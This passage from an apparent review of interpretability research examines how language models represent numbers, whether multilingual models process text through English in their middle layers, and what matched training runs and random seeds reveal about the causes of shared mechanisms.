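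Levy and Geva's causal test doesn't separate the two accounts. In Llama 3 8B, they rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which for the 7 in 375 should change the number to 325. The model then gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the model uses this information. But half a turn of a period-100 circle would also change 375 to 325. For the units digit, half a turn also changes whether the number is odd or even. If the model stores parity in a separate period-2 wave, as in the helix account, the edit may have left the old parity in place, which could explain some of the failures.

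Both accounts also predict that models will often get one digit wrong and the others right. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit. Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave, more than 70% were off by exactly 10. These errors are evidence against the idea that the models add along a single number line, because that would make off-by-one errors the most likely.

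Carrying is a better test. If GPT-J added digit by digit and sometimes failed to carry, answers that were 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. This is evidence against digit-by-digit addition in GPT-J, but a model that receives each digit as a separate token might still use it.

### Many small heuristics

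Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, challenge the addition procedure more than the number representation. They argue that models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, but that many neurons each apply simple rules. For example, one neuron's favoured tokens include "5", "05" and "005", and they classify it as responding both to a pattern in the result and to a range of results.

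For 37 + 25, one neuron might support answers ending in 2 and another answers in the sixties, so 62 gets the most support. Such rules are compatible with a helix, because a neuron could detect answers ending in 2 from the period-10 circle. They also resemble Zhou and colleagues' division between the answer's approximate size and its last digit.

The accounts differ on whether the model first builds a helix representing the sum, which later neurons then use. If it does, shifting that helix by one should raise the answer by one on nearly every problem, for example from 62 to 63 for 37 + 25. If neurons instead respond directly to 37 and 25, many of them would still support 62 after the shift, and the effect would vary from problem to problem. Removing a neuron should then also mainly affect the problems that match its rule.

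Kantamneni and Tegmark's results suggest that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix, which the important neurons in later MLPs mostly read from. The evidence for Llama is less clear. Patching the helix had less effect there, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B with activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J. Llama could use both the helix and a different method.

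### The same representation with different procedures

Models can share the helix but add in different ways. In Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, attention layers do much of the computation that finds the last digit. In GPT-J, attention mainly moves the two numbers to the last token, and the MLPs do the adding, although the periods are nearly the same in both models. Fine-tuning or the different methods of analysis could account for some of this difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that even one-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic can use circles in more than one way.

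*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irregular embeddings cause errors. In the smallest Llama 3 model, its wave-based probe could not identify 0, 4, 977 or 999. Adjusting these four numbers' embeddings to fit the general pattern reduced errors on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. The pattern seems to help this model add, though four numbers are a small sample.

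But a model can add accurately without periodic embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues found little of the pattern in the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B. The tokenizer can't explain this exception, because the smaller OLMo 2 models also have a token for every number up to 999, and their embeddings do show the pattern. The 32B model might still build a helix in its later layers, which a researcher would have to check, as with Gemma or Qwen.

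## Decoding middle layers to test for English-centred processing

Most of the experiments so far used English prompts. Models such as Llama 2 can also answer in languages that make up a tiny part of their training text, possibly by working in English and translating the result at the end. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with the logit lens. A model's latent language is the language of the tokens decoded from its middle layers with the lens, regardless of the languages of the prompt and answer. In Llama 2, whose training text is 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, the latent language was English.

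### From "fleur" to "花"

One of Wendler and colleagues' prompts gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. The next token should be "花", the Chinese for "flower". They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so the lens gives the probability of each word directly. They applied the lens at the last token of the prompt, after every layer. The table shows their results for translation into Chinese in Llama-2-70B.

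| Layers | Entropy of the predictions | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English ("flower") |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese ("花") |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. In the first 40 layers, it is close to the 15 bits that equal probability for all 32,000 tokens would give, so the lens reveals almost nothing. Wendler and colleagues think the model uses these layers to join tokens into words and build up their meaning. In the next 30 layers, the entropy is equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens, and "flower" is much more probable than "花". The Chinese word dominates only in the last ten layers.

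The order was the same in the 7B and 13B models, and when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. Initial results from Mistral 7B matched. In most languages, English came first even when the model only had to repeat a word, which requires no translation, but in Chinese, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer is the cause, because every Chinese word they tested had its own token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

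### English words or shared concepts

These results could mean that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". Alternatively, its middle layers may hold a concept of a flower, shared across all languages, that lies closer to the output vector for "flower" than to the one for "花" because the model saw so much English in training.

The logit lens can't distinguish between these readings, because it only takes the dot product of the activation with each token's output vector, and both readings can give the same dot products. For example, if the activation contains only a shared concept vector, its dot product might be 9 with the output vector for "flower" and 6 with the one for "花". The lens would then show "flower" as about 20 times as probable as "花" (e^(9−6) ≈ 20), even though the model has not translated anything into English.

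Wendler and colleagues favour shared concepts, partly because of the token energy, which measures how close an activation h is to the output vectors:

E(h)² = [average of cos²(h, uₜ) over tokens t] / [average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over pairs of tokens s and t]

where uₜ is the output vector of token t. Output vectors themselves score 100% on this scale, on average, while the activations in the middle layers score about 20%. Much of what these activations contain therefore has no bearing on the next token, and the lens ignores it. That leaves room for a concept with more content than an English word, but it doesn't show that the content is neutral between languages.

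### Moving a concept between translations

Patching can show whether the model handles the concept separately from the language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on pairs of translation prompts in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). In their example, the model translates the German word for "book" into Italian in the source run, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the target run. They copied the last token's activation from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time.

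| Layer patched | Most probable answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

The last token therefore receives the output language first and the concept a few layers later. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual recall found the reverse.

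The result still leaves open whether the model has one concept of a book or a separate version for each input language, with a separate translation step for each pair of languages. If the activation at a word is the sum of a concept vector and a language vector, then averaging over several input languages gives

average activation = concept + average of the language vectors

and the concept survives. If the two are entangled, the average should be a muddle that the model can't use.

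Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations at the word for "book" over prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They then inserted the average at the word for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt, in a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability, higher than after patching from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise the probability in this way, so the gain doesn't come simply from averaging out noise. When they inserted the average into a prompt that asks for a definition, the model described the concept about as well as when it received the word itself.

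These findings also held in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. Because this replication used an intervention and covered models from five developers, it is stronger evidence for a common mechanism than lens readings alone. However, Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, not words that lack a ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

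The averaging test shows that the languages share a representation rather than relying on a separate translation step for each pair, but it doesn't entirely rule out English as a pivot. If the model converted all five words into an internal version of the English "book", the five activations would share that content, and their average would work just as well.

### Steering with English vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, compared English with other languages more directly. They first had four models write 720 sentences each across Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. The table gives the results for Mandarin.

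| Model | Languages in training, by their count | Mandarin included | Words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | No | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | No | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | No | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | Yes | 41% |

The share falls as the number of training languages rises. Schut and colleagues also consider whether model size explains this, but Aya has half as many parameters as the Llama model and still passes through English less often.

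English appeared mostly for nouns and verbs. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French words, but no English version of "du" or "le". Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose content words in English and handle grammar in the output language. The difference may be partly an artifact of the method, because "du" has no single English equivalent to look for.

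They then steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the activations:

h ← h + γv

where v is the difference between activations on text about the topic and on other text, and γ sets the strength. Vectors from English text worked best in general, even when the prompt and the output were in another language and the alternative was a vector from that same language. If the concepts were equally close to all languages, Schut and colleagues argue, vectors from every language should work equally well.

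However, the models know English best, so English text may give a cleaner estimate of a vector shared across languages. Vectors for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar, which supports this. The steering results are at least as consistent with a shared representation that leans towards English as with literal translation into English.

The results for Qwen2.5 are more mixed. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), steering the 3B model towards English processing made its answers in other languages more accurate and more consistent with its English ones. The same steering could make the 32B model's answers more consistent but less accurate. In the middle layers, activations for the same question in different languages were also less alike in the larger model than in the smaller one, and Gemma showed the same difference between sizes.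 A larger model may have room to store some information separately from English, so a result from a 3B model may not hold for the rest of its family.

### Japanese as a latent language

All these models were trained on a great deal of English. If English has a special role, English should also appear in the middle layers of a model that is equally good at another language. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 and two models for Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 after continued pretraining on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp is a model its developers trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English. All three have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers.

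| | Llama 2 | Swallow | LLM-jp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2,000 billion | 100 billion more | 300 billion |
| English share | 89.7% | 10% | 50% |
| Japanese share | 0.1% | 90% | 50% |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 43,176 | 96,867 |
| Latent language, Japanese answers | English | English and Japanese | Mainly Japanese |
| Latent language, French answers | English | Mainly English, some Japanese | More English than Japanese |
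| Latent language, Chinese answers | English | Mainly English, some Japanese | More Japanese than English |

Zhong and colleagues used the logit lens on 166 words, chosen so that their Chinese and Japanese versions had different characters. When a word had several tokens, they multiplied the tokens' probabilities.

LLM-jp is the most informative case because it did not start from an English-centred model. It processed Japanese with almost no sign of English in the repetition and missing-word tasks. LLM-jp and Llama 2 therefore both process text through a language they handle well, which for Llama 2 is English.

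However, "dominant language" doesn't quite describe this route. Two languages are equally common in LLM-jp's training data, and the one that appeared in its middle layers depended on the answer's language, which would not happen if the model had a fixed pivot. Concepts shared across languages may explain the switch. Dumas and colleagues found that the output language reaches the last token before the concept does. An activation that combines "music" with "answer in Chinese" may lie closer to the Japanese word than to the English one, because Japanese and Chinese are more alike.

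Swallow's results don't fit a simple link between the training mix and the language that appears in the middle layers. Over both stages, it was trained on about 1,804 billion English tokens and 92 billion Japanese ones, a ratio of nearly 20 to 1, yet Japanese still appeared in its middle layers. The Japanese text came last, which may have given it more influence. Swallow's vocabulary also has about 11,000 more tokens than Llama 2's. If many of these are Japanese words, the lens could detect Japanese more easily even if the underlying concepts had hardly changed. The English in Swallow's middle layers probably comes from Llama 2's weights and is not independent evidence.

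LLM-jp differs from Llama 2 in even more ways, including its developer, its amount of training and its vocabulary, which is three times as large. Only matched bilingual training runs could isolate the effect of the language mix.

### More languages and more developers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic, with one model that had continued pretraining and one balanced model for each. On missing-word tasks in the language each model specialises in, most of the models with continued pretraining relied mainly on English, although the specialised language appeared from the early layers. The balanced models relied mainly on the language they specialise in. Lucie-7B, the balanced French model, sometimes gave English words a higher probability, probably because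 some of the test words have the same spelling in both languages.

With four languages, the pattern is harder to attribute to one unusual model or to the Japanese writing system. In translation tasks, the latent language also tended to resemble the source language in earlier layers and the target language in later ones.

Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answers depend on the country. When they asked for the longest river in Japan, the English-centred model's middle layers first favoured the Mississippi. If those layers already held the right concept and the lens only displayed it in English, the lens should have shown a Japanese river's name. The English influence therefore extends to the content of the answer, at least in this case. This could happen without any translation if the model starts from the rivers most common in its training data and takes the country into account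 only later.

Models trained on a broader mix of languages still show some English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. In English-to-Chinese translation, English was the most probable language in Llama-3.1-8B until the final layers. Aya-23-8B also favoured English, but several other languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Cohere describes Aya's pretraining corpus as balanced but has not released it, so its share of English is unclear.

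In the same task, Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama 2 further trained on Chinese. This seems to conflict with the finding that most models with continued pretraining rely mainly on English. But Chinese was also the language of the answer, so its early appearance does not necessarily mean that the model was working through a separate latent language. The developers also added about 20,000 tokens to this model's vocabulary, which raises the same measurement problem as in Swallow.

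### Other probes on the same activations

The latent language also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three probes to the same activations in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One was the logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's activation with a learned transformation so that it predicts the final layer. The third was a probe that fits a cluster to each language's activations in each layer, without using the output vectors, and calculates which cluster a new activation most likely belongs to.

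On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two probes did. In Llama 3.1, for instance, it still showed a strong English signal where the clusters already favoured the language of the question. The English signal in earlier studies may therefore be partly an artefact of the logit lens.

The other probes also have biases. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final prediction, so it could convert an English intermediate step into the output language, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clusters come from text in each language, so they may detect a lasting trace of the prompt's language even while the model works with shared concepts. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to decide which probe is right, and they did not intervene on the activations.

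The effect of the training mix persisted in their controlled translation tests, which again used the ordinary lens. When English was neither the source nor the target language, English words competed strongly in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, an open model with stronger multilingual performance. Instruction tuning made little systematic difference, so comparing a base model with a chat model is less of a problem here than comparing models with different training mixes.

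Evidence that doesn't depend on output vectors also points to shared processing. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* studied models that, like Mixtral, choose among several MLPs (called experts) for each token. This choice, called routing, differed between languages in the early and late layers but was much more similar in the middle ones. Models performed better in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. This correlation doesn't show that English-like routing improves performance, because having more training text in a language could produce both.

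## Training matched models from scratch to separate the causes

LLM-jp and Llama 2 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether the language mix alone caused Japanese to appear in LLM-jp's middle layers. Every comparison between released model families has this problem. Testing more families helps only a little, because developers change many things at once.

Researchers can test whether a factor causes models to differ by training two models that are identical except for that factor. They also need to train two models that differ only in random seed, because the starting weights alone can change what a model learns. If the first pair differs more than the second, the factor caused the extra difference.

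### A spike without separable classes

Fu and colleagues used this approach to find out where the periodic patterns in number embeddings come from. They trained a baseline transformer with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using the Llama 3 tokenizer. They then changed the text, the architecture or the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training).

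For each model's number embeddings, they measured the Fourier spectrum and how well a linear probe could predict a number's remainder after division by T. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

When T = 10, guessing is right 10% of the time, which gives a κ of 0. An accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 0.5.

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system trained on ordinary text. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models, and two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and FastText. The raw frequencies of numbers show the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The probes succeeded on only some of these systems.

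Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how a spike can occur without a successful probe. Let e(n) be the embedding of n, for N numbers in total. Sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder, and let μᵣ be the average embedding in class r and μ the average of all the embeddings. Then

Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σᵣ ‖μᵣ − μ‖²

where Φ_T is the Fourier power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). The right-hand side doesn't depend on the scatter within each class.

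According to the theorem, a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a successful probe. If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can do better than chance. But for any power C and any margin ε, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier is more accurate than 1/T + ε.

Their proof uses embeddings with a single dimension:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n divided by T, rounded down. Take the numbers 0 to 9, with T = 2 and A = 1, so that the classes are the even and the odd numbers.

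| | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Best accuracy with one cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.01 | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 1, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 | 100% |
| B = 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 | 60% |

The class averages are exactly 1 apart in both rows, so both rows have the same power at period 2. But in the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and a linear classifier can cut the line only once. With 1,000 numbers instead of ten, the classifier's best accuracy would be 50.1%.

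The first half of the theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose two even numbers are at −1 and 1, and two odd numbers are both at 0. Both groups average 0, but a cutoff at 0.5 still classifies three of the four numbers correctly. The claim does hold for logistic regression, the kind of linear probe that Fu and colleagues trained, because its fitted weights are zero when the classes have the same size and the same average.

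Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a probe can use whichever direction separates the classes best. Fu and colleagues measure this with the largest value, over all directions v, of

(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

where S_B describes the spread of the class averages and S_W the spread within classes. They trained an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but this ratio was about a hundred times smaller. The periodic signal in its embeddings was buried under variation that had nothing to do with the last digit.

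### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text to find out which features of the text make the classes separable. In one version, they replaced each text's numbers with a run of numbers from other texts, which kept the usual sequences of numbers but broke their connection to the surrounding words. In another, they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency. They also limited attention to either short windows or stretches of text containing at most one, two or eight numbers.

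| Training condition | κ for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per stretch | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per stretch | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| One number per stretch | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn by frequency | Chance |

The spikes were nearly identical in all these conditions, including the last one, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. The probe's success depends on which words and which other numbers appear near each number. Swapping the numbers reduced that success more than keeping them apart did, so the surrounding words contribute a lot even when the model cannot relate one number to another.

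The effects of other numbers and of longer context are harder to separate. A stretch with only one number is also shorter than the original, so part of the drop from 85.4 to 45.0 may come from the missing words. Shorter windows also contain fewer numbers.

These results make the frequencies that Štefánik and colleagues found in three model families weaker evidence of similarity. Models could share those frequencies simply because people everywhere favour the same numbers. Successful probes in several families are better evidence, because a probe succeeds only if the model has learned something from context.

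Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on addition. The one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. They connect this difference to the separable classes, but the random numbers also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, such as which are larger.

### Architecture and optimizer

With the original text, architecture mattered most for the LSTM. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, newer designs that also carry a running memory instead of using standard attention, did nearly as well as the transformer. The table gives κ for the last digit under two optimizers, the widely used AdamW and the newer Muon.

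| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not trained | Near chance |

Reading text step by step therefore can't be what limited the LSTM. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, κ rose to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even. All the model families in this literature have such connections. The LSTM also had about half as many parameters outside its embeddings as the transformer, so this comparison changed more than one factor.

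The optimizer's effect depended on the architecture. Muon helped the transformer and Gated DeltaNet but not Mamba-2. Fu and colleagues used a single learning rate for each optimizer, so the gaps may partly reflect how well those rates suited each model. Even so, two families could differ because their developers chose different optimizers, and a researcher could wrongly attribute that difference to their data.

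### Addition with one token or several

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition problems. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. In the other, every number and every sum was below 1,000 and had its own token. They trained two seeds with each optimizer.

With several tokens per number, the model has to work with remainders. To add 4,700 and 2,600, it adds the last groups, 700 and 600, writes 300 and carries 1. In general, each output token is

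cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1,000

Since 1,000 = 2³ × 5³, a representation that tracks remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 is useful for this. Models trained with either optimizer showed sharp spikes at these periods, and the probes were nearly perfect. In the models Fu and colleagues trained, one matrix serves as both the input embeddings and the output layer, so training to produce the right output token directly shapes the embeddings. The effect could be weaker in a family like Pythia, which has separate matrices.

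When each number is a single token, no sum passes 999, so nothing requires the model to treat numbers as cyclic. The results varied with the optimizer and the seed. Training with Muon produced spikes at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and the probes stayed near chance. One AdamW run suddenly learned to add new pairs after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens of training, while the other never did.

The two tasks also differ in the size of the numbers, so Fu and colleagues compared two tokenizers on the same six-digit problems. The pattern appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This comparison is better evidence, though giving every six-digit number its own token requires about a million tokens, and each gets far less training.

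The explanation based on remainders is incomplete. In base 15, models learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, as the explanation predicts. In base 16, each output digit is also a remainder, but the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues suggest that periodic structure helps only when the base is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 2 × 5 or 3 × 5, because the model can then split the problem into smaller ones. They proposed this after seeing the result and did not test other bases.

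### What changes with the seed

All these comparisons need a baseline for how much two models differ when only the seed changes. Trott measured this for "1-back" heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is its average attention to the previous token:

R = [1/(n − 1)] Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

He calculated this on ten English stories for nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 points in training. He then tracked the highest score in each model. In all four sizes, this score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every seed and size explained 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher scores.

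The location of these heads was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, they usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Oh and Demberg found similar heads at different depths in Gemma and Llama, but the seed might partly explain that difference. Each released model comes from a single training run, so we can't confidently attribute the difference to the model family.

The agreement on timing is less impressive than it looks, because every curve starts low and ends high, which makes a good fit easier. Most of the 16 measurements also come from the first 1,000 steps, with long gaps afterwards. Every Pythia model was trained on the same corpus with the same number of tokens per step, so heads in another family could form at a quite different time.

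Seeds can also affect which version of an algorithm a network learns. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on tasks such as working out the result of reordering five items twice. All the networks they analysed turned each reordering into a matrix and multiplied the matrices. But several sets of matrices work, and across 50 seeds with the same data and architecture, the networks learned different sets and different numbers of them. Addition on a clock face is a special case of this method, in which the matrices are rotations at different frequencies. Two networks could both add by rotation but share few frequencies, so a researcher who looked only for the first network's frequencies in the second would wrongly report a failed replication.

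### When binding and abstract rules emerge

Li and Webb varied data and architecture to find out when networks learn to use abstract roles instead of particular tokens. In their main task, the network sees one example of a rule, such as "A B B" or "A B A", with arbitrary tokens in place of the letters. It then gets two new tokens and has to supply the third by the same rule.

The networks had the same design as GPT-2 Small. The test for an abstract representation averaged the activations at the example's third token for each rule, then subtracted one average and added the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the other rule's answer, measured when each network first reached 95% accuracy on the task.

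| What varied | Least diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | Two: 5% | Ten: 95% |
| Tokens that always have the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

With few prompts, the networks did not generalize, so they had no mechanism to find. A network that had seen each token in only one role could complete new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but its flip rate was near zero, so it must have used some other method. With 100 tokens and two rules, such a network failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles.

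However, the flip rate of networks with small vocabularies rose sharply when training continued long after they had solved the task. Vocabulary size therefore affected when the abstract representation appeared more than whether it did. Two teams that stopped training at different points could disagree about whether the mechanism exists in the same architecture.

Removing features of the transformer had little effect on the flip rate. It was still 100% when the network used separate MLP weights for each position, or the same matrix for queries, keys and values. It was about 90% when a small learned network replaced the query-key comparison. A plain MLP also reached 100%, though it took about 40,000 steps to master the task instead of 20,000.

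Li and Webb exchanged IDs in a similar way in their binding test. They averaged the activations at the last token over prompts that asked about the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and exchanged the two averages. When tested on entities left out of the averages, the transformer and the plain MLP both gave the other pair's attribute every time.

In a second experiment, Li and Webb compared "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" with "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The answer to both is "friendly". But when they copied the output of either of two first-layer heads from the first prompt into the second, the model's answer shifted towards "tall". The heads must have carried something like "first pair", which in the second prompt is "Bob tall".

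Both experiments changed the ID at the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt changed the IDs at the names and countries. The two experiments therefore show that a small network looks up a pair by an ID, but give less evidence about how it assigns IDs to pairs. The fixed-role condition, where the flip rate fell to 44%, is closer to ordinary text than the varied condition, since "Alice" is almost always a name and "France" a country. Large models evidently learn binding IDs from such text anyway, so the diversity they need may come from the range of names, facts and tasks.

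The small networks only partly reproduced the circuit that earlier research had found in large language models for similar rule tasks. In large models, some attention heads identify the rule and others apply it to the new tokens. Li and Webb found only the first kind in the small networks, which instead applied the rule by gradually rotating the activation at the last token so that the output layer could read the right answer.

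### Adding a second language

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained the kind of matched bilingual models that the latent-language studies lacked. They wanted to test whether a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. Their 40 models share a 310-million-parameter architecture, a tokenizer and a training recipe. Some were trained only on English, and the others on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and Persian.

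Independently trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's representations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each fell between 50 pairs of opposites. "Wedding dress", for example, might lie closer to "red" or to "white". For each pair of opposites, the disagreement between models a and b is

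D = average over concepts w of |x_wᵃ · uᵃ − x_wᵇ · uᵇ|

where x_w is the concept's vector and u is the direction from one opposite to the other. From this they subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds, so zero means that the second language had no effect beyond chance.

A bilingual model must train for longer than a monolingual one to see as much English. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran two comparisons, one matching the amount of English and the other matching training time. They ran each with shared and with separate English documents. The table shows the median excess disagreement over the eight languages.

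| What the two models have in common | Shared documents | Separate documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The excess was above zero for all eight languages in all four comparisons. It was largest in the middle layers on average and close to zero in the token embeddings. The excess remains when either quantity is equal, so neither explains it alone. But the other quantity still differs in each comparison, so the second language may account for only part of the excess in each.

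Other measures show a smaller effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours in the two models, the excess was only 0.015 in the contextual layers, less than the 0.029 in the token embeddings. They trained one seed for each bilingual condition, so the differences between languages may be partly due to chance.

These results fit the finding that the training mix affects the middle layers, but they don't show which language those layers favour. Mukherjee and colleagues did not decode the layers with the logit lens or test whether the shifted concepts change what the models write.

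### What small models can miss

All these models are far smaller than the ones whose mechanisms they are meant to explain, and their results may not hold at larger sizes. In Fu and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models, probes for the remainder after division by 3 stayed near chance. With the same probe on released Llama 3 models, κ was 34.3 at 1 billion parameters, 73.7 at 3 billion and 99.8 at 8 billion. The matched runs alone would have suggested that models don't learn this remainder from ordinary text.

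A network's size can also affect which solution it learns first. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, Li and Webb's standard network first solved the rule task without an abstract representation and developed one much later. A smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it solved the task. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the non-abstract solution.

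The amount of text differs even more than the number of parameters. Llama 3's corpus has more than 15 trillion tokens, about 1,500 times as many as Fu and colleagues' corpus and 150,000 times the 100 million tokens processed in Mukherjee and colleagues' longest runs. Matched runs can show that a factor can produce a difference between models, but not that it produced a particular difference between Llama and Qwen.

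## How independent the compared models are

Researchers can isolate the cause of a mechanism in a small model by comparing training runs that differ in one factor, but they can't retrain Llama or Qwen this way. For released models, they have to infer the cause from which models share the mechanism and what else those models have in common.

### Four reasons for a shared mechanism

Two models may share a mechanism because the task requires it, because their training texts share incidental statistical patterns, because their architectures favour it, or because one model was derived from the other. These explanations predict different effects on the mechanism when the task, training text, architecture or parent model changes.

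| Why the models share it | New training text | New tokenizer | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task requires it | Remains | Remains, unless the tokenizer changes the task | Remains |
| The texts share incidental statistics | Disappears if the new text lacks them | Usually remains | Remains |
| The architectures favour it | Remains | Remains | Changes or disappears |
| One model descends from the other | Remains while the model keeps the inherited weights | Remains while the model keeps the inherited weights | Seldom testable, since a new architecture usually needs new weights |

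A tokenizer can change the task because it determines what the model has to predict. In Fu and colleagues' addition experiments, only the models that split numbers into groups of digits had to work with remainders.

Number frequencies alone can produce the spikes in number embeddings, which fits the explanation from incidental statistics. Part of self-repair comes from normalisation, which fits the architectural explanation. Descent leaves a more specific trace, the same heads in the same positions. For example, chat models inherit retrieval heads from their base models.

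Several causes can also act together. In Li and Webb's small networks, binding IDs appeared in both a transformer and a plain MLP, but they appeared much less reliably when the training data had little variety.

### What developers disclose about their data

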